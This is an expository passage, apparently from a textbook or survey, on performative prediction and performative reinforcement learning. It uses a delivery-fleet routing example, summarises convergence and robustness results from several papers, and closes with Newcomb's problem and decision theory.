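The environment is policy-dependent because a vehicle's travel time on the back road depends on where the policy sends the other vehicles. At present, x is 0.2, the back road takes 24 minutes and the average travel time is 28.8 minutes.

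A certainty-equivalent planner treats the 24 minutes as fixed and sends every vehicle by the back road, which then takes 40. A robust planner whose uncertainty set runs from 21 to 27 minutes does the same, because even 27 is less than the motorway's 30. The set covers the likely measurement error at x = 0.2 but not the change in travel time as x changes. More data at the same share would only narrow the set around 24. Widening it to include 40 would make the planner send every vehicle by the motorway, for an average of 30 minutes, which is longer than the average at x = 0.2. No fixed range can represent how the back road's travel time depends on the number of vehicles using it.

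Retraining on the latest travel times does not correct the fleet's mistake. After measuring 40 minutes on the back road, the fleet moves every vehicle to the motorway. The back road is now empty and takes 20 minutes, which the fleet can learn from public traffic data, so it sends every vehicle back. The share of vehicles on the back road keeps swinging between 1 and 0, and the average travel time is 35 minutes, even though each new plan uses an accurate measurement.

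| Share on the back road | Time on the back road | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 28.8 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 28.75 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 |

At x = 0.5 both roads take 30 minutes, so the fleet has no reason to change. This policy is performatively stable, meaning it is the best policy for the environment its own deployment produces. The performatively optimal policy has the best result once its effect on the environment is counted. Here it is x = 0.25, with an average travel time of 28.75 minutes.

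Retraining would not stay at the optimal share. At that share the back road takes 25 minutes, so one more vehicle would save 5 minutes by using it. But that vehicle would also delay the others on the back road by a combined 5 minutes, which cancels the saving. Retraining doesn't account for this delay because it treats the measured times as fixed. It doesn't reliably reach the stable share either. At x = 0.49 the back road takes 29.8 minutes, and the fleet sends every vehicle there again.

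### Adding a penalty

A penalty on changes can stop the swings. Suppose the fleet minimises the predicted average time plus

(L/2)(x − x₀)²,

where x₀ is a fixed share called the anchor and L is the strength of the penalty. If the current share is x, the back road takes 20 + 20x minutes, and the next share is

x₀ + (10 − 20x)/L,

or the nearest limit if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. A change in the current share changes the next one by 20/L times as much, in the opposite direction. The updates therefore converge from every starting point if L is greater than 20. With L = 40 and an anchor of 0.2, the share goes from 0.2 to 0.35, 0.275 and 0.3125 and settles at 0.3. With L = 10 and the same anchor, it ends up swinging between 0 and 1.

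The final share is (Lx₀ + 10)/(L + 20), so it depends on the anchor. The table shows the results for L = 40.

| Anchor | Final share | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 28.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 28.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 30 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 35.6 |

The penalty makes all four cases converge, but the last one converges to a worse result than sending every vehicle by the motorway. An anchor of 0.125 leads exactly to the optimal share. Choosing that anchor deliberately would require knowing how strongly the back road responds to traffic, which is enough to calculate the optimal share directly.

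Another option is to penalise each change from the previous share instead of the distance from a fixed anchor. The share then converges to 0.5 from any starting point if L is greater than 10. At that share, the fleet takes 30 minutes, 1.2 minutes longer than before it began retraining.

### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the general theory of performative prediction in 2020. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, trace the name to "performative utterances", sentences such as "I promise" that carry out an act instead of describing one. A prediction can similarly affect the outcome it predicts. If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A navigation system that recommends the fastest route can cause a traffic jam on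 it.

The theory describes the environment's response with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Let Risk(θ, D(θ′)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model θ′ produces. A model θ′ is stable if θ = θ′ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ′)), meaning that no other model has a lower average loss on the data θ′ produces. An optimal model minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)), where the data change with the model. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, neither property implies the other in general. Repeated retraining finds a stable model if the loss curves strongly enough and the data respond smoothly enough to the model.

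A stable model is also easier to recognise than an optimal one. One can deploy it, collect data and check whether another model would do better on those data. Checking that a model is optimal requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the first methods for performative reinforcement learning were all designed to find stable policies. The next section covers methods for finding the optimal one.

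### Extending the theory to policies

When a policy changes the transition probabilities, it also changes which states the agent can reach and how often. Mandal and colleagues handle this by describing a policy by its occupancy measure d, where d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The policy's value is linear in d, since it is the sum of d(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions. To be consistent with the transition probabilities, d must also satisfy a constraint at each state, which is that the discounted visits to the state equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the discounted visits that lead to it.

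They assume that the environment responds smoothly. If the occupancy measure changes from d to d′, the rewards change by at most ε_r times the distance between d and d′, and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times that distance. All distances are Euclidean. This assumption guarantees that a stable solution exists, but not that retraining will reach it. For example, the back road responds smoothly, but the fleet's share still swings between its limits. Because the predicted average time is linear in x, the best plan jumps from one extreme to the other when the back road becomes slightly slower than the motorway.

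Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract (λ/2)‖d‖² from the objective, where ‖d‖ is the Euclidean length of d. This penalty has nearly the same form as the fleet's. The entries of d add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the sum of their squares is lowest when they are all equal. The anchor is thus a policy that takes every action in every state equally often, as far as the transitions allow. For the fleet, this penalty would equal one with an anchor of 0.5 and L = 2λ.

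The proof that retraining converges has to deal with a complication. When the transition probabilities change, so does the set of possible occupancy measures, and a solution from one round may be impossible in the next. The proof goes around this problem in four steps:

1. Replace the planning problem with its dual, an equivalent problem that has one variable h(s) for each state and no constraints on these variables.
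2. Show that the dual objective curves upwards in every direction, so a small change in its gradient moves its lowest point only a little.
3. Use the smoothness assumption to limit how much the gradient changes when the environment responds to a new policy.
4. Convert the solution back into an occupancy measure with the formula d(s, a) = [ r(s, a) − h(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ] / λ.

The division by λ in the last step is what makes the penalty effective. The larger λ is, the less the new occupancy measure reacts to changes in the rewards and in h. Altogether, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable solution by at most

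12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / ( λ(1 − γ)⁴ ),

where S is the number of states. This factor corresponds to 20/L in the fleet example, and retraining converges if it is below 1.

The condition can require a very large penalty. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, fixed transitions and an ε_r of only 0.01, the formula requires λ to be at least about 76,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of this size would hold every entry of d within 0.0001 of its value without rewards, so the policy would be stable because the rewards had almost no effect on it. This is a sufficient condition, though, and a much weaker penalty may be enough in practice.

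Mandal and colleagues also prove convergence for a program that takes only one gradient step per round instead of solving the whole planning problem. The proof requires a large enough λ, a step size of 1/λ, and transitions that respond only weakly to the policy.

### Learning the response from data

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the new environment exactly after each deployment. In practice it has only the data that its latest policy collected, so every round of retraining is an offline learning problem. Mandal and colleagues assume that these data cover what the next policy needs, meaning that the best new policy visits any state-action pair at most B times as often as the deployed policy did. The fleet violates this assumption when it sends every vehicle by the motorway, because its data then contain nothing about the back road.

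If the assumption holds, retraining gets within any chosen distance δ of the stable solution with high probability. The data needed per round grows with the square of B and with 1/δ⁴, so halving δ requires sixteen times as much data.

### How far a stable policy is from the best one

Mandal and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions. If the policy takes the first action with probability θ, the rewards are 1/2 − εθ for the first action and 1/2 + εθ for the second. Whenever θ is above zero, the second action looks better, so the only stable policy never takes the first. Its reward is 1/2 per step. The average reward for other values of θ is

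1/2 + ε(θ − 2θ²),

which is highest at θ = 1/4, where it equals 1/2 + ε/8. Taking the worse action a quarter of the time pays off because it raises the reward of the better one. The fleet's average time has the same shape, 30 − 10(x − 2x²), and also has its best point at 1/4.

The example also suggests that the loss is small when the environment responds weakly, since the gap of ε/8 shrinks with ε. Mandal and colleagues prove a general version of this. With the right λ, the value of the policy that retraining finds falls short of the optimal policy's value by at most a constant times the larger of

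S^(5/3) A^(1/3) ε^(2/3) / (1 − γ)^(14/3) and εS / (1 − γ)⁴,

where A is the number of actions and ε is now the larger of ε_r and ε_p. The bound goes to zero as ε does, but it is useful only for extremely weak responses. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the first expression is about 27,000, while no policy's value can exceed 10. Mandal and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis would improve the bound.

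A larger λ brings the stable and optimal solutions of the penalised problem closer together, but it also moves both away from the solution of the original problem. In the fleet's penalised problem with an anchor of 0.2, the stable share is 0.3 and the optimal share is 0.225 when L = 40. When L = 400, they are 0.214 and 0.205. Both are then close to the anchor, so the quality of the result is limited by the quality of the anchor.

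### Retraining in a grid world

The experiments by Mandal and colleagues use a grid on which a main agent guides a figure from a starting cell to a goal. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 or 0.02 points for entering an ordinary cell and 0.5 for a hazardous one. Other agents, the followers, can overrule the main agent's choice of direction by majority, but each agent that intervenes loses 0.05 points. Each follower has a distorted map, with a random 30% of the cells redrawn, so the followers may intervene when there is no need or steer the figure into danger. They adapt to the main agent's policy, which makes them part of a changing environment for the main agent.

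A parameter sets how sharply the followers respond to changes in the main agent's policy. At a low setting the response is smooth, so a small policy change shifts their choices only slightly, but at a high setting it can reverse them. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the response was smooth but not at the sharpest setting. When the response was moderately smooth, retraining converged only for large enough λ, and converged faster as λ increased. These results agree with the theory, although a λ of 1 is far smaller than the values the theorem tends to require.

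Retraining with a single gradient step per round converged when the step size was small but not when it was large. When the main agent learned from sampled trajectories, more samples brought it closer to the stable solution. The experiments mostly measured how much the policy still changed from one round to the next, and did not measure how far the stable policies fell short of the performatively optimal one.

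### Responses that jump

The theory assumes that a small change in the policy causes a small change in the environment. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) notes that this assumption is hard to verify and can be false when the environment contains other decision makers. For example, a competitor may ignore a price until it falls below a threshold and then change its whole strategy. When responses jump like this, there may be no single stable policy.

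One solution is to choose at random among several policies. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) treats retraining as a case of follow-the-leader, a classical method that picks the option that would have done best over all past rounds. It proves that a random choice among all the models trained so far becomes stable on average, however the environment responds. Stable on average means that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the same sequence of data.

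Using all past data helps the fleet too. With L = 10 and an anchor of 0.2, retraining on the latest travel time makes the share swing between 0 and 1. If the fleet uses the average of all past travel times, the share goes from 0.2 to 0.8, back to 0.2, then to 0.4, where it stays. Without any penalty, however, the share keeps swinging even with averaging. A random choice among the past policies is then close to an even mixture of 0 and 1, which takes 35 minutes on average. Any fixed share would have averaged about 30 minutes with the travel times that those policies produced. The usual guarantees for follow-the-leader assume a loss with some curvature, which here comes only from the penalty.

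Mandal extends the idea to policies with a method called Hedge, which gradually raises the probability of actions that have done well. He distinguishes two kinds of stability for a mixture of policies, both of which mean that a different policy would gain nothing in the environments the mixture produces. Global stability compares the mixture with every other policy. Local stability weights each possible change of action by how often the current policy visits the state where the change is made.

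A policy can be locally stable even though another policy is clearly better, if the improvement requires several changes at once. Suppose a vehicle could reach a shortcut by turning left at one junction and right at the next. The current policy goes straight on at the first junction and would turn the wrong way at the second. Changing only the first decision gains nothing because the vehicle would still miss the shortcut, and changing only the second has no effect because the vehicle never reaches that junction.

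Mandal proves that Hedge reaches local stability without any assumption about how the environment responds. The remaining gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Global stability is sometimes impossible, as in one of his examples, where every mixture falls short of it by at least a fixed amount.

If the policy can change the transition probabilities, even abruptly, only within a limited range ε_P, Hedge comes within a constant times γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of global stability. Mandal also proves that no method that learns only from its own trajectories can always do better than a constant times γε_P/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, and ignoring the constants, these limits are 9 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the best achievable result could be anywhere between them.

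### Environments that adjust gradually

Many environments take time to respond. Suppose the council adjusts the traffic lights on the back road to the amount of traffic, so that each week the travel time moves half of the remaining way to its final value. If the fleet raises its share from 0.2 to 1, the back road takes 32 minutes after one week, 36 after two and 38 after three, on its way to 40. Data from the first week would greatly understate the new policy's effect.

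Rank and colleagues compare three ways of retraining a policy in an environment that adapts to it. Repeated retraining updates the policy after every round. Delayed repeated retraining, which Gavin Brown and colleagues developed for prediction models, keeps the same policy for several rounds and then updates it using only the data from the last one. Mixed delayed repeated retraining, which Rank and colleagues introduce, also keeps the policy for several rounds but uses data from all of them. It takes more samples from later rounds, with m from the first, mv from the second, mv² from the third and so on, where v is greater than 1.

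With three rounds and v = 1.1, the last round supplies about 37% of the data. For the fleet, the mixed estimate of the back-road time would be 35.5 minutes, compared with 38 from the last week alone and a final value of 40. The mixed estimate is more biased but less noisy, because it uses about 2.7 times as many observations. Shrinkage also accepts more bias in return for less noise, and here the earlier weeks serve as the prior.

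The theory for all three methods assumes that the policy and the previous environment each have limited influence on the next environment, so that the environment settles if the policy stays the same. Under this assumption, the two delayed methods need fewer updates than repeated retraining, although they may need more rounds in total. They also need a weaker penalty if the environment depends mostly on its own past and only slightly on the policy. Mixing reduces the number of samples needed per round, especially when the environment changes slowly, because old data then stay relevant for longer.

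These comparisons are between the conditions that each method's proof requires, and a particular environment can behave differently. If half of the adjustment happens each week, weekly retraining converges for the fleet if L is above about 6.7. If the fleet instead waits for the travel time to settle before each update, L must be above 20, as before, because waiting removes the damping that the slow response provides.

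Rank and colleagues tested the methods on a similar grid world with one follower. In each round, the follower replaced a fixed share of its old policy with a response to the main agent. They ran 20 trials of about 12,000 deployments each, with 1,000 sampled journeys per deployment. The delayed methods updated the policy every three rounds. Mixed retraining settled fastest and varied least between trials, whether the follower replaced 50% or 15% of its policy in each round.

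Mixed retraining also settled fastest when the follower replaced 85% or 95% of its policy in each round. Rank and colleagues had expected repeated retraining to do better there, because earlier data help little when the environment responds almost immediately. They attribute the result to mixed retraining's larger number of samples, which apparently reduced the noise enough to outweigh the bias.

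To measure convergence, Rank and colleagues compared each policy's occupancy measure with the average of the last ten in the same run. This shows how soon the policy stops changing, but not whether the final policy is good. They checked the returns separately and found that all three methods ended with similar values. They attributed the remaining differences to the follower's starting conditions, so the advantage of mixed retraining in these tests was its speed and steadiness.

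## Acting when the environment's response is itself uncertain

To find the performatively optimal policy, an agent needs information about how the environment would respond to policies it has not yet deployed. The agent can fit a model of the response to data from several deployments and optimise through that model. Alternatively, it can make small changes to its policy and measure their effect on deployed performance.

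### Fitting a model of the response

The delivery fleet from the last section sends a share x of its vehicles by a back road and the rest by a motorway that always takes 30 minutes. At the current share of 0.2, the back road takes 24 minutes. Suppose the operators assume that its travel time changes in a straight line with the share:

24 + b(x − 0.2).

Data from the current share reveal nothing about the slope b, because the term that contains it is zero there. If a trial at 0.3 gives a time of 26 minutes, b is 20. The fleet's average time is

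x(24 + b(x − 0.2)) + 30(1 − x),

which is lowest at x = 0.1 + 3/b. With b = 20, this gives the optimal share of 0.25.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic's general version of this procedure. The operators deploy models drawn at random from an exploration distribution, fit a response model to the resulting data, and choose the model with the lowest predicted loss, taking its own effect into account. This "plug-in" method is certainty equivalence applied to the response, and the response model can be misspecified. If the back road jams at shares above 0.35, even precise trials at 0.2 and 0.3 won't show it. Lin and Zrnic argue that the benefits of efficient optimisation still outweigh the errors of a fitted model.

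Data from a single deployed model are rarely enough to show how predictions affect outcomes. For example, some US school districts predict which students will graduate and give extra help to those with a low predicted chance. If one model made all the predictions, students with the same record received the same prediction, so the data don't show how they would have done with a different prediction.

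### Measuring the gradient

At x = 0.2, the fleet's average time changes at a rate of −6 + 0.2b as the share rises, or −2 if b = 20. The −6 is the saving for each vehicle that switches. Retraining leaves out 0.2b, the delay to vehicles already on the back road. Zachary Izzo and colleagues estimate this term with a fitted response model. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the complete rate the performative gradient.

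An agent can also measure this rate without a response model. If b = 20, the average time is 28.822 minutes at a share of 0.19 and 28.782 at 0.21. Dividing the difference of −0.04 by the change in share, 0.02, gives a rate of −2.

But 0.04 minutes is only 2.4 seconds. If the fleet's daily average varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 minutes, the fleet needs 1,250 days at each share to reduce the standard error of the difference to half its size. Shares of 0.1 and 0.3 differ by 0.4 minutes, so 13 days at each would give the same relative precision. The wider spacing saves time, but it takes the fleet further from a share known to work, and the estimate can be biased if the back road's response isn't linear.

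### A gradient method for reinforcement learning

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, extends this idea to policies with many action probabilities. Its objective is the policy's value in its own environment plus λ times an entropy term. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction in which to change the action probabilities, so that they still sum to 1 in every state.
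2. Evaluate two policies, one a small step δ along this direction and one a step δ against it, each in the environment it produces.
3. Divide the difference between their values by 2δ, repeat for many directions, and combine the results into an estimated gradient.
4. In every state, find the action with the highest gradient entry, and move a fixed fraction of the way towards a policy that nearly always takes it.

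Every action keeps a minimum probability. This allows the small steps in both directions and avoids the edge of the policy space, where the gradient of the entropy term becomes infinite.

Like the theory of retraining, the proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to the policy. It also assumes that the rate of this response changes gradually and that the agent visits every state with some minimum frequency under any policy. The method then finds a nearly stationary policy, meaning one that no small change would improve by much. A stationary policy need not be the best one, so the paper adds a condition called regulariser dominance, which requires λ to be large relative to the strength of the environment's response. Under this condition, every stationary policy is performatively optimal for the objective with the entropy term.

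The number of policy evaluations required to come within e of the optimum with this method grows roughly as 1/e⁴, so halving e multiplies it by about sixteen. The permitted error of each evaluation also shrinks as e². If the agent evaluates policies by averaging sampled runs, halving e therefore multiplies the runs per evaluation by about sixteen and the total number of runs by about 256.

The experiment used a simulated environment with five states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The reward for an action equalled the probability with which the policy took it. A policy that always takes the same action in each state earns 1 per step, or 20 in total after discounting, while a uniform policy earns 1/4 per step, or 5 in total, which is the lowest possible value. Both the new method and ordinary retraining started from the uniform policy. Retraining stayed there because every action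 earned 1/4, so switching actions appeared to bring no gain. The new method raised the value both with and without the entropy term.

This is a clear example of a stable policy that is far from optimal, but it is a weak test of the theorem. The paper's formula for regulariser dominance would require a λ of at least 20,000 here, even if the transitions were fixed, but the experiment used 0.5. The uniform policy is stationary without being optimal, which is what the condition is meant to rule out. The method could probably leave that policy only because step 4 always moves by a fixed fraction, however small the estimated gradient is.

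The experiment also evaluated about 800,000 policies, which took less than two hours in simulation but would take more than 2,000 years at one real deployment a day. Mandal notes that a method by Basu and colleagues, also from 2025, finds performatively optimal policies too, and that both methods depend on regularity conditions.

### When the slope is uncertain

Suppose the fleet's operators can't run enough trials to measure b, and know only that it lies between 10 and 40. The table shows the average time in minutes for several shares.

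| Share on the back road | b = 10 | b = 20 | b = 40 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 28.91 | 28.86 | 28.78 | 28.91 |
| 0.2 | 28.80 | 28.80 | 28.80 | **28.80** |
| 0.25 | 28.63 | 28.75 | 29.00 | 29.00 |
| 0.4 | 28.40 | 29.20 | 30.80 | 30.80 |

The plug-in answer for b = 20 is a share of 0.25. It saves 0.05 minutes per journey if b is 20 and adds 0.2 minutes if b is 40. The worst-case answer is 0.2, the share at which the fleet collected its data. If the fleet sends more vehicles by the back road, the worst case is a steep slope, because the road then slows down a lot. If it sends fewer, the worst case is a gentle slope, because the road then speeds up very little. Either change makes the worst case longer than 28.8 minutes.

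The worst-case policy stays at 0.2 whenever the range for b includes 30, the slope for which 0.2 is optimal. If the operators could narrow the range to 10–25, it would move to 0.22. Minimax regret gives a share of 0.25 even with the full range. At that share, the fleet's average is at most 0.225 minutes worse than the best possible, compared with up to 0.4 minutes at a share of 0.2.

The robust choice isn't always the current policy. Suppose the fleet had collected its data at the stable share of 0.5, where both roads take 30 minutes. The average time would then be 30 + bx(x − 0.5), which is lowest at x = 0.25 for every positive b, so the operators would know the optimal share without knowing the slope.

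### The distributionally robust performative optimum

*Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) presents a general method for handling errors in the response model. The nominal distribution map D gives the predicted data distribution D(θ) for each decision θ. The uncertainty set contains every map whose distribution at each θ is within a Kullback-Leibler divergence r of D(θ). The distributionally robust performative optimum is the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over this set. Each decision's loss includes its own effect on the data, so the method looks for an optimal decision rather than a stable one.

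The worst case has a simple form, closely related to Hansen and Sargent's multiplier formula. For a loss ℓ, it is the minimum over positive numbers m of

m ln E[exp(ℓ/m)] + mr,

where the average E is over the nominal distribution D(θ). For a fixed m, the task is to minimise the average of exp(ℓ/m), which gives high losses extra weight. Any method that finds the ordinary performative optimum can do this, so Xue and Sun alternate between improving the decision and adjusting m.

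The usual guarantee for uncertainty sets applies if the set contains the true map. Xue and Sun also give upper bounds on how far each solution falls short of the true optimum. The bound for the plug-in solution depends on the response model's largest error at any decision. For the robust solution, the radius has to cover the error only at the decision that solution chooses, and the bound is then roughly proportional to the square root of r times the variance of the loss at the true optimum. Xue and Sun acknowledge that these bounds may not be tight, so comparing them doesn't prove that the robust solution is better.

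With this set, the fleet with b = 20 moves towards the road whose travel time is certain as the radius grows, whereas with a range of slopes it stayed at the share where it had data. If journey times on the back road follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, a radius of r = 0.125 lets the adversary add up to 2 minutes at any share, including 0.2. The fleet then minimises its predicted average time plus 2x, and the best share is again 0.2. With a larger radius the share keeps falling, and once the adversary can add 10 minutes, every vehicle takes the motorway.

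Xue and Sun tested the method on real credit records combined with a formula for how applicants respond. Applicants could change three of nine features to make a default look less likely. The model used a response strength of 0.5, while the true strength varied around this value. A larger radius made the loss more even across the possible strengths, and its worst-case benefit was greater when the range of strengths was wide. In another test, the model was correct about how two features responded but wrongly treated the other seven as fixed. Robustness again helped when the error was moderate or large, but the plug-in solution was better when the model was correct.

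Someone still has to choose the radius. One of Xue and Sun's procedures takes a list of response maps that the operators want to guard against and searches for the smallest radius that covers all of them at the robust decision. It gives no guarantee for unlisted responses.

### Robust retraining

*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses robust retraining instead of a model of how the environment responds. In each round, the algorithm builds an uncertainty set around the data distribution that the previous decision produced, then chooses the decision with the lowest worst-case loss over that set. It looks for a robust stable point, which is a decision that minimizes worst-case loss over the uncertainty set around the distribution that this decision produces.

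The convergence proof covers cases in which the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus a regularising term. Each round then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most

εβ / (c + c′),

where ε limits how far the data shift when the decision changes, β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes, c is the curvature of the loss and c′ is the curvature of the regularising term. Retraining converges if this factor is below 1. In one setting, the regularising term is proportional to the squared length of the parameter list plus a constant, and its strength grows with the radius. Robustness therefore steadies retraining in the same way as the fleet's penalty did.

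The worst-case loss of the stable point exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most 2ε²K²/(c + c′), where K is an upper bound on how quickly the loss changes with the data. A larger radius reduces this bound but also changes the worst-case loss, so the true loss may not improve. For example, if the fleet's penalty of strength L = 40 pulls the share towards 0, retraining settles at a share of 0.17 and an average of 28.9 minutes, slightly worse than before retraining began.

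Jia and colleagues also used credit records with simulated responses from applicants. They trained on 200 records for 50 rounds, tested on about 3,600 others, and repeated this 50 times. Robust retraining converged faster than ordinary retraining, although it still diverged when applicants responded too strongly. On the test records, it did consistently better than ordinary retraining when the response was strong but had little advantage when it was weak. Robust retraining amounted to adding a squared penalty to a standard classifier, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of regularisation from any other benefit of robustness.

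Mandal mentions a later paper, published in 2025 by Pollatos and colleagues, on finding stable policies when some of the feedback is corrupted. Their method protects against faulty observations of the environment, while Xue and Sun's protects against faulty predictions of its response.

### The price of learning the response

If the fleet stays at 0.2, it will never learn the slope. A one-week trial at 0.25 would give 24.5 minutes if b is 10, 25 if it is 20 and 26 if it is 40, ignoring noise. The trial adds at most 0.2 minutes per journey. If b is 10, the fleet can then move to a share of 0.4 and save 0.4 minutes per journey from then on. If b is 40, the best share saves only 0.025 minutes per journey, so recovering the time lost in the trial takes eight weeks.

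The known range for b also rules out some trials. Only shares between 0.15 and 0.6 can beat the current one for some slope in that range, so the fleet never needs to try sending every vehicle by the back road. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a similar method by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues. After deploying one model, the operators can calculate how any other model would have done on the data the first one produced. A limit on how strongly the environment can respond then bounds how well the other model could do if they deployed it.

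If the back road adjusts gradually, a short trial can give the wrong value of b. With b = 40 and only half of the adjustment in the first week, the trial at 0.25 shows 25 minutes instead of 26. The operators conclude that b is 20 and stay at 0.25, where the average eventually rises to 29 minutes.

Loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new lending model, and the bank may wait years more to see who defaults. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that collecting response data through real deployments could be very expensive or even unethical, and they know of no data set that records a full distribution map in this way. Such deployments can also harm people whom the operators' objective leaves out. The fleet's average, for example, doesn't count delays to other drivers on the back road. A school district that varied its predictions at random would learn how much its extra help achieves, but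 some students who needed the help would not get it.

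## Environments that predict the policy

A trial deployment shows how an environment responds once a policy is in use, but an insurer who tests a shuttle's software in a simulator responds before the first journey. Suppose she grants the operators a discount worth 10 if the simulated shuttle slows down at empty crossings, and keeping its speed there saves time worth 1. Once the operators have paid the premium, keeping speed gains them 1 whether or not they received the discount. But software that keeps its speed is unlikely to get the discount.

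### Newcomb's problem

The insurer's offer has the structure of Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing 1 and an opaque box containing either 10 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put 10 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, or left the box empty if it predicted that she would two-box.

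| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | 10 | 0 |
| Takes both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The argument for two-boxing is that it yields 1 more in each column. The argument for one-boxing is that players who one-box usually find 10 in the opaque box, while players who two-box usually find it empty.

The accuracy of the predictor determines which policy earns more. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use these payoffs with a predictor that reads the policy's probabilities. If the policy one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, it predicts one-boxing with probability

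q = αp + (1 − α)(1 − p).

The opaque box is worth 10q on average, and the policy collects the extra 1 with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is therefore

10q + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

If the predictor's accuracy α is greater than 0.55, the expected reward rises with p, the probability of one-boxing, so one-boxing every time is the best policy. Below 0.55, two-boxing every time is best, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns 5.5 on average. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 1.

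The usual version of the problem has $1,000 in the transparent box and $1 million or nothing in the opaque one, which lowers the threshold to 0.5005. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Newcomb's Problem* give the predictor an accuracy of 99%. One-boxing then earns $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the player's choice cannot change its contents, and the theory recommends taking both boxes. A friend who could see inside would give the same advice whatever she saw. Two-boxers end up poorer, but defenders of the theory reply that the game is unfair, since one could design a game to punish any kind of agent. The theory recommends two-boxing only to an agent that chooses after the prediction. Operators who choose the shuttle's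 software before the insurer tests it influence her prediction, so under causal decision theory they should install software that slows down.

Evidential decision theory judges an action by the average outcome among cases in which the agent takes it. One-boxing is evidence that the box is full, so the theory recommends it whenever accuracy exceeds 0.55. Critics object that the theory lets an agent act to obtain good news without improving anything. In a problem called XOR blackmail, a house has termites with probability 0.01, and they would cost the owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay $1,000, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying proves that the house is free of termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying.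 But a policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for refusing. A defender can answer that, among owners who hold the letter, those who pay lose far less. The policy of paying costs more only because an owner who follows it gets the letter 99% of the time instead of 1%.

Causal and evidential decision theory both do badly in counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. But a player who has already seen heads can only lose by paying, so both theories recommend refusing. Updateless decision theory instead recommends the policy that looked best before the player observed anything, which here is to pay.

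### What a learner of action values finds

Bell and colleagues study what ordinary reinforcement learning does in such settings. One of their examples resembles the townspeople who step out once they know that the shuttles slow down. Careful driving may do better in a trial where driverless cars pick a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, but once a careful policy is widely used, other drivers learn to cut in front of the cars.

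A Newcomb-like decision process is a Markov decision process whose transition probabilities and rewards also depend on the policy π. For instance, the reward becomes R(s, a, s′, π). Unlike a model from game theory, it doesn't assume that other people respond rationally.

Bell and colleagues study value-based agents, which estimate the future reward after each action in each state, update these estimates from experience, and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, one in which every action taken has the highest value given that the agent follows that policy. If the agent settled on any other policy but continued to explore, its estimates would approach the true values under that policy, including the value of a better action. The better action would eventually have the highest estimate, and the agent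 would move away from the policy. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is also performatively stable, because no other policy would do better in the environment it produces.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, if a policy one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 1. Two-boxing earns more at every p, so the learner shifts towards it, and both averages fall as it does. The learner can settle only on always two-boxing, which earns 1, whereas always one-boxing would earn 10.

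This result requires the predictor to read the policy's probabilities. If it instead predicts each action with a fixed accuracy, an agent that occasionally two-boxes to explore usually finds the opaque box empty. The reward then depends only on the action, and an ordinary learner can learn that one-boxing gives more reward. The result also requires continued exploration. Without it, the actions the policy still takes must be equally good, but an untried action may be better. An agent that stops exploring while it happens to be one-boxing can therefore keep one-boxing.

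A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the policy, but there may be several. Suppose an agent plays against a copy of its own policy, and both receive 2 if they choose action A, 1 if they choose B and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A is ratifiable, and so is always choosing B, because switching to A while the copy chooses B would earn nothing. Choosing A one third of the time is also ratifiable, but its average reward is only 2/3. This existence result doesn't determine which of these policies the agent will reach.

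### Learners that never settle

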